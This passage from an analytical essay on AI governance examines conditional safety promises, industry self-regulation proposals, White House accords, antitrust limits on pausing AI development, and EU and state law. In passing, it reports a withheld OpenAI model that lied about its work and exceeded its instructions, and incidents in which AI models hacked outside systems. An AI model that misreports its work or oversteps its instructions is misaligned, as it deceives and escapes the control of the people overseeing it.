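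OpenAI gave up a planned product and any sales it would have brought, though Pearl gives no figure for them. This is good evidence that a leading developer will cancel a release over safety problems. But OpenAI also had a commercial reason to hold the model back, because businesses don't want software that lies about its work or exceeds its instructions. And neither problem falls clearly within the three areas where OpenAI's 2025 framework requires safeguards: biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks and AI self-improvement. OpenAI may therefore have simply been maintaining the quality of its product.

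Anthropic probably gave up more in April 2026, when it restricted Claude Mythos Preview to selected organisations, which could use it to secure their software. It did so because the model was much better at hacking than earlier models. For about two months, Anthropic went without general sales of its strongest model. On 9 June it released Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class, to everyone, with safeguards that passed some requests to a weaker model.

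Anthropic's February policy had no threshold for cyberattacks, so its written commitments did not clearly require the restriction. A developer that is ahead can also wait with less risk of losing customers, since they have no equally good model to switch to. If criminals had used Mythos for a major attack, Anthropic could have faced new laws, which the payoff model represents as a higher pL.

Neither decision tests whether a developer would keep an expensive promise while a competitor pulled ahead. The test would be whether a developer delayed releasing a model that worked well and that customers wanted, because it failed a safety threshold, while a competitor sold an equally capable one with weaker safeguards.

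### When a conditional promise can hold

A conditional promise is not necessarily weaker than an unconditional one. Suppose two developers can each wait for better safeguards or release a model now. If both wait, each gets 8, counting profit and the lower risk of disaster. If both release, each gets 4. If only one releases, it gets 10 and the one that waits gets 2. (The numbers are invented.)

If the first developer promises to wait no matter what, the second can earn 10 by releasing. Suppose instead that the first promises to wait only as long as the second does. If the first takes a fraction t of the period to notice a release and respond, the second earns 10t + 4(1 − t) by releasing. This is less than the 8 it would earn by waiting if t is below two thirds. A conditional promise with a quick response therefore gives the second developer a reason to wait, which the unconditional promise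 does not.

This only works if each developer can see what the other is doing. Anyone can see a release, but outsiders can only partly test safeguards, and they cannot watch a company train a model or use it internally. Anthropic admits that it will often lack the information to tell which of its situations applies. A developer that wrongly thought its competitor had been careless would release too, leaving both worse off, with 4. The joint limits that OpenAI's leaders proposed in November 2026 would need a way to deal with the same problem.

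Every developer able to build such a model also has to take part. A new developer that has promised nothing could release an unprotected model and give all the others grounds to relax their own protections. In this respect, competitor clauses are more fragile than the Production Code, which required the studios to follow its rules whatever outsiders released.

A developer abandons a promise when it relaxes it because compliance has become expensive, before the conditions it set for doing so are met. Similarly, the film studios ignored a code they had just adopted when they were short of money between 1930 and 1934. Anthropic's revision falls between abandoning a promise and relaxing it under the stated conditions. Anthropic followed its procedure for changing the policy, and it acted before the higher safeguards had forced it to stop anything. But in its announcement, it did not claim that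 any competitor had passed a threshold without equivalent safeguards, which was the condition in its old footnote. Competitors now know more about when Anthropic intends to wait, but they also know that it can change those terms again with its board's approval, after consulting the trust.

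## Proposals for rules that bind all AI developers

An AI developer that tightens its rules can lose customers to competitors that do not, and it can loosen those rules at any time. Several proposals would replace or supplement individual company policies with common rules, ranging from voluntary labels to laws with large fines.

### Ratings for AI products

ProMarket, a publication of the University of Chicago's Stigler Center, has proposed a rating system for AI modelled on American film ratings. An independent body would test the products that developers chose to submit and give each a label such as "child-safe" or "mental-health appropriate". An app store or a school could look for the label instead of reading each company's usage policy.

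State attorneys general could sue a company that misrepresented its rating, under existing laws against deceptive business practices. But the proposal doesn't make anyone responsible for refusing unrated products. ProMarket attributes the success of film ratings to public accountability and the studios' concern for their reputations. The theatres that refused unrated films, and the cities that were ready to classify films themselves, probably mattered at least as much. A company that expected a bad rating for its chatbot could release it unrated unless app stores or payment companies insisted on a rating.

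Chatbots are also harder to rate than films, because a developer may replace the underlying model within months. A brief test could also miss problems that appear only in long conversations, as they did with Grok's companions for teenagers. The ratings body would have to retest a product after each major update or rely on developers' answers to a questionnaire, as ratings bodies do for downloaded games. Small companies could least afford the repeated tests.

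Ratings help most when the person at risk, or that person's parent, chooses the product. They would do little about biological weapons, because the victims of an attack have no say in which model the attacker uses.

### A supervised industry body

Thomas, a Harvard law student, proposes a supervised self-regulatory organization for AI, an industry body that sets legally binding rules for all firms under a public agency's oversight. His model is the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which regulates more than 3,000 American brokerage firms. United Artists could resign from the film industry's association and keep releasing films, but a brokerage that leaves FINRA can no longer trade securities. FINRA can also fine, suspend or permanently ban a firm. The Securities and Exchange Commission, a federal agency, approves the organization's rules and requires most of FINRA's directors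 to be independent of the industry.

Congress would create a similar agency for AI and make membership compulsory for companies above a certain size, measured by computing power, revenue and research spending. The Frontier Model Forum, an existing association of large developers, would write the rules, and the agency would have the final say. The rules would cover catastrophic risks such as biological weapons and cyberattacks on vital infrastructure.

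Suppose a new model scores above a set threshold in a test of whether it could help someone make a biological weapon. Its developer would have to run further tests before release, and if the results were poor, it would have to add safeguards or withhold the model. If the developer released it anyway, the industry body could suspend the model and fine the company. If the body did nothing, the agency could go to court. Small changes to the tests would take effect immediately, though the agency could reverse them. Larger ones would go through public comment and take months.

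Thomas argues that no developer would then lose business by being careful, because all of them would have to meet the same standard. That would be true among the members, but the rules would not cover companies below the size threshold or foreign developers that publish open-weight models. American law could stop companies from hosting such a model, but it could not recall the copies people had already downloaded.

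The body might have only a dozen members, each with a seat on the board, and it would depend on them for fees and expert staff. The comics association was in a similar position in the 1980s, when it had four active publishers and DC got most of the changes it wanted by threatening to drop the seal. An AI developer could not make that threat if membership were compulsory, but it could still press for weak rules. Thomas would counter this with independent directors, whistleblower protection and an agency willing to intervene. He also thinks a dozen companies would be easier to watch than the 3,000 brokerages among which the fraudster Bernie Madoff hid.

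City Journal, the magazine of the free-market Manhattan Institute, also favours a body like FINRA, but wants the industry to design it before Congress gives it powers. Citing a paper by the law professor Aram Gavoor, it adds that putting the industry's rules into federal law could help override conflicting state laws. This would make the plan more attractive to developers, but it would also give them a reason to write mild rules, since these might replace stricter state ones.

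### How companies kept their 2023 promises

Joint promises need no new law, and AI companies have made them before. In 2023 the Biden White House obtained eight voluntary commitments from 15 companies, and Apple joined the next year. Their promises included testing models for dangerous abilities, protecting the trained parameters from theft, and helping people recognise AI-generated images and sound. Griffin (2023) objected in *How to Avoid Repeating the Self-Regulatory Fallacy with AI* that the promises came with no penalties or watchdog.

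In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) divided the commitments into 30 specific points and credited a company with each one that its own published documents showed it had met by the end of 2024. The average score was 53%. OpenAI scored highest, with 83%, followed by Anthropic with 80%. Apple scored lowest, with 13%.

Companies scored best where compliance also helped them sell. All 16 described what their models could do, but only OpenAI and Anthropic had agreements to share non-public information with the government. The average score for protecting trained parameters was 17%, and 11 companies scored zero.

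These figures measure what companies disclosed as well as what they did. A company might guard its models carefully but say little about how, for security reasons. Some high scores are misleading, because a company that made no image or audio models automatically got credit for the promise to label such models' output. MIT Technology Review had earlier asked the first seven signatories directly and got replies from six, according to a summary by Wang and colleagues. It also found more progress on testing and watermarking than on sharing information.

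We cannot tell from the scores whether the promises changed how the companies behaved. The companies that signed first averaged 69%, compared with 45% for those that signed two months later, but Wang and colleagues suspect that the first group's business already fitted the commitments better. The White House had set up no way to monitor the companies, so a careful developer could not easily tell whether its rivals were keeping their promises.

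### The White House accord of 2026

On 29 September 2026 Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX signed a one-page accord with President Trump, after a series of incidents in which AI models hacked outside systems. Each company promised internal safety controls, an outside auditor to check them, and a board committee to read the auditor's reports. Trump called the accord "morally binding" (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*).

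It had no deadlines until December, when the companies agreed to the dates that Stan (2026) lists in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*:

| Deadline | What each company should do |
|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Form an internal safety team, hire an outside auditor and publish a timetable for technical controls |
| 31 January 2027 | Have minimum internal standards for those controls, and aim to hold a meeting of an independent board committee |

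Outside auditors could give developers the evidence about their rivals that the 2023 commitments did not provide. But the auditors have no deadline, and none of the dated commitments requires a company to publish the auditors' findings. The standards are also internal, so an auditor may be checking a company against rules the company wrote.

The accord has no penalties. Its text mentions that the steps might later become law, but on the day of the signing Trump also promised not to limit AI development. In the payoff model, that promise keeps pL (the expected cost of legislation) low. The accord also doesn't cover some large companies. *‘This is a start’* (Stan, 2026) reports that Jeff Bezos, Amazon's founder, and the heads of Microsoft attended the lunch where the other companies agreed to it, but neither Amazon nor Microsoft signed. The burden on the companies that did sign is probably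 small, because they were already taking some of the steps.

### Agreed limits on capability

On 30 November 2026, OpenAI leaders Sam Altman and Greg Brockman went further, proposing that developers agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability and raise each limit only after showing that their safeguards were adequate. The Next Web's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026) reports that they suggested perplexity as the measure.

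Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text. If a model consistently gives the correct next word a one-in-four chance, its perplexity is 4, and a perfect predictor would score 1. Because perplexity is a single number that a developer can calculate before releasing a model, a shared limit based on it would be easier to write down.

Anthropic's Jared Kaplan replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). He published Anthropic's figures and offered to work with OpenAI, but argued that perplexity misses much of what makes a model capable and is easy to manipulate. A limit on perplexity would also push developers towards reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and is rewarded for success. For example, that training can make a model much better at hacking without making it better at predicting text. Film studios found a similar gap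 in the ratings system when they filled PG-13 films with bloodless gunfights.

Even with a better measure, agreed limits would have the same weaknesses as conditional promises. Members could not easily check one another's unreleased models, and a developer outside the agreement could overtake them. Compared with the White House accord, the limits would also require members to give up far more and carry greater legal risk.

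### When rivals may agree

American antitrust law restricts agreements between competitors to produce less. The television code's limits on commercials had this problem, and an agreement to delay better AI models might be treated the same way.

A good motive is a weak defence in antitrust law. The 1978 Supreme Court ruling that counted against the broadcasters concerned engineers who had argued that price competition would make their work unsafe. *Toward Trustworthy AI Development* (2020) recounts that the Court called this argument "a frontal assault on the basic policy" of antitrust law. The report adds that competitors can still lawfully cooperate on some projects if they take proper precautions.

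*Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (2025) applies antitrust law to proposals for a coordinated pause. A developer that independently decides to stop work on a dangerous model has probably not made an agreement that the law could prohibit. The legal risk rises if several developers sign a contract to test their models, tell one another about failures and pause until the models are safe, because a court could see the pause as a restriction on output. Anthropic's revised promise, which depends on what its competitors do, carries less legal risk than a contract as long as Anthropic has no understanding with them.

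Official guidance gives developers little certainty. In December 2024, the two federal antitrust agencies withdrew their general guidelines on cooperation between competitors, leaving companies to rely mainly on court decisions. A developer can ask the Justice Department for its view of a particular plan, but customers can still sue even if the answer is favourable.

On 12 September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay calling for the industry to slow down together, and the heads of OpenAI, xAI and Google DeepMind publicly agreed with him. Six days later, four people who paid for chatbots sued the companies. They claim that the exchange was an illegal agreement that would make their subscriptions less valuable (Huamani, 2026, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*). The plaintiffs accept that each company may slow down on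 its own and, according to Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026), that the companies may lobby for regulation.

The plaintiffs may struggle to prove their case, because publicly supporting a proposal does not necessarily mean agreeing to carry it out. But Stan (2026) reports in *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* that Amodei had written that coordination would need an antitrust waiver, while Altman said OpenAI would not wait for one. The White House accord looks safer because it calls for companies to check their products and does not limit what they may build. Thomas's industry body would avoid most of the antitrust problem, since Congress would authorise the cooperation by law.

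### Europe's voluntary code and the law behind it

The European Union's AI Act already applies to every developer selling general-purpose models there, wherever the developer is based. It requires developers of the most capable models to assess and reduce serious risks. A code of practice published in July 2025 explains how they can do this.

Developers can choose whether to sign the code, but they must obey the Act either way. *Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) explains that a developer that follows the code is presumed to meet the corresponding legal duties. One that does not sign has to show in some other way that it complies. The paper counts 24 signatories, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Meta refused to sign and so gave up one way of showing compliance, but it is still bound by the Act, whereas a film company that left the Production Code escaped its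 rules.

Since 2 August 2026 the European Commission has been able to evaluate models, restrict their sale and fine developers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher (The Next Web, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access, and fine providers 3%...*). Restricting sales may deter a large developer more than the fine. In the payoff model, a single fine of 3% deters only breaches that would raise revenue by less than 3%. If the developer also lost its European sales, and these made up a fifth of its revenue, its sales elsewhere would have to rise by about 29% to cover the fine and the lost sales.

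The code leaves a lot to developers' judgement. They must consider four dangers: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; loss of control over AI; and harmful manipulation. If a risk is unacceptable, they must withhold the model. But they choose the tests and safeguards they consider "appropriate", and no regulator has to approve a model before it goes on sale. Gardhouse and colleagues also report concerns that large American developers had privileged access while experts were drafting the code. That access would have given them some influence over the standard that regulators now use to judge them.

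Europe also uses a voluntary code to explain a legal duty to label AI-generated content. *Watermarking Without Standards Is Not AI Governance* (Nemecek, Jiang and Ayday, 2025) argues that developers hesitate to add strong watermarks (hidden marks) on their own because users may prefer a competitor's unmarked output. OpenAI held back its text watermark for years. The version it introduced in 2026 is automatic only in the EU, which suggests that OpenAI acted because of the law rather than the 2023 promises.

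A legal duty to mark AI-generated content is hard to enforce without a technical standard. Nemecek and colleagues took ten marked pieces of text and audio and altered each in two ways, such as by paraphrasing the text or changing the audio's speed. The detectors recognised only one of the 20 altered versions, compared with 19 of 20 for images and video. The sample was tiny, but it shows that a developer could add a mark, as the law requires, and still leave most altered text unidentifiable.

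### State laws on companion chatbots

American states have concentrated on chatbots that act as friends or therapists. Illinois has banned some forms of AI therapy. California's Senate Bill 243, in force since January 2026, requires companies that offer companion chatbots to have a procedure for users who talk about suicide. If a company knows that a user is a child, it must remind the child at least every three hours that the chatbot is not human and that they should take a break. It must also take reasonable steps to keep the chatbot from producing sexually explicit images for children. Anyone harmed can sue for at least $1,000 per violation.

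The law applies to small companies as well as large ones, so a developer cannot gain an advantage in California by ignoring it. It can do little about a teenager who runs an open-weight model at home. Its duties towards children also depend on the company knowing a user's age, which gives a careless company a reason not to find out.

Voluntary promises can have legal consequences even where no statute requires the same thing. Wildeford points out in *The promises and perils of voluntary commitments for AI safety* that courts deciding whether a company was negligent often look at what similar companies do. If most developers test their models for a known danger, one that skips the test may find it harder to defend itself after an accident. A common practice can therefore affect even companies that never promised to follow it. However, courts apply this standard only after someone has been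 harmed, and developers could weaken it by relaxing their practices together.

### Large firms and lawful speech

Rules that bind every company can protect the ones that help write them. ProMarket warns that different state laws will burden start-ups far more than large developers with legal departments. It puts the average start-up's budget at $55,000 a month. Whatever their motives, the publishers who founded the Comics Code also banned the words that sold William Gaines's comics.

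Thomas replies that the most advanced models already cost billions of dollars to develop, so the cost of compliance would keep few competitors out. That is convincing for companies training such models, which are the ones his proposal covers. It is less convincing for small companies that adapt open-weight models, and a ratings system would probably cover many of these companies. Large developers could also favour rules that suit their own technology, such as a requirement to monitor every user, which publishers of open-weight models cannot meet. Smaller companies could object during public comment and agency approval, but they would need the time and money to do so.

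The other objection is that common rules could suppress lawful speech. When each developer sets its own policy, an adult who cannot get an erotic story or a campaign leaflet from one chatbot can try another. A shared ban would remove that choice, as the Production Code did for films about homosexuality. ProMarket recognises that a single ratings body could impose the views of a few dominant companies, and proposes dividing control among developers, regulators, consumer groups and academics, with members serving limited terms.

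Labels would restrict speech less than bans, unless app stores refused everything with an adult rating, as console makers do. Thomas's proposal avoids most of the difficulty by covering only catastrophic risks, so each developer can still decide what to allow on erotica and politics. If a body supervised by a government agency restricted lawful speech, the agency's approval would make the rule easier to challenge under the First Amendment than a purely private code.
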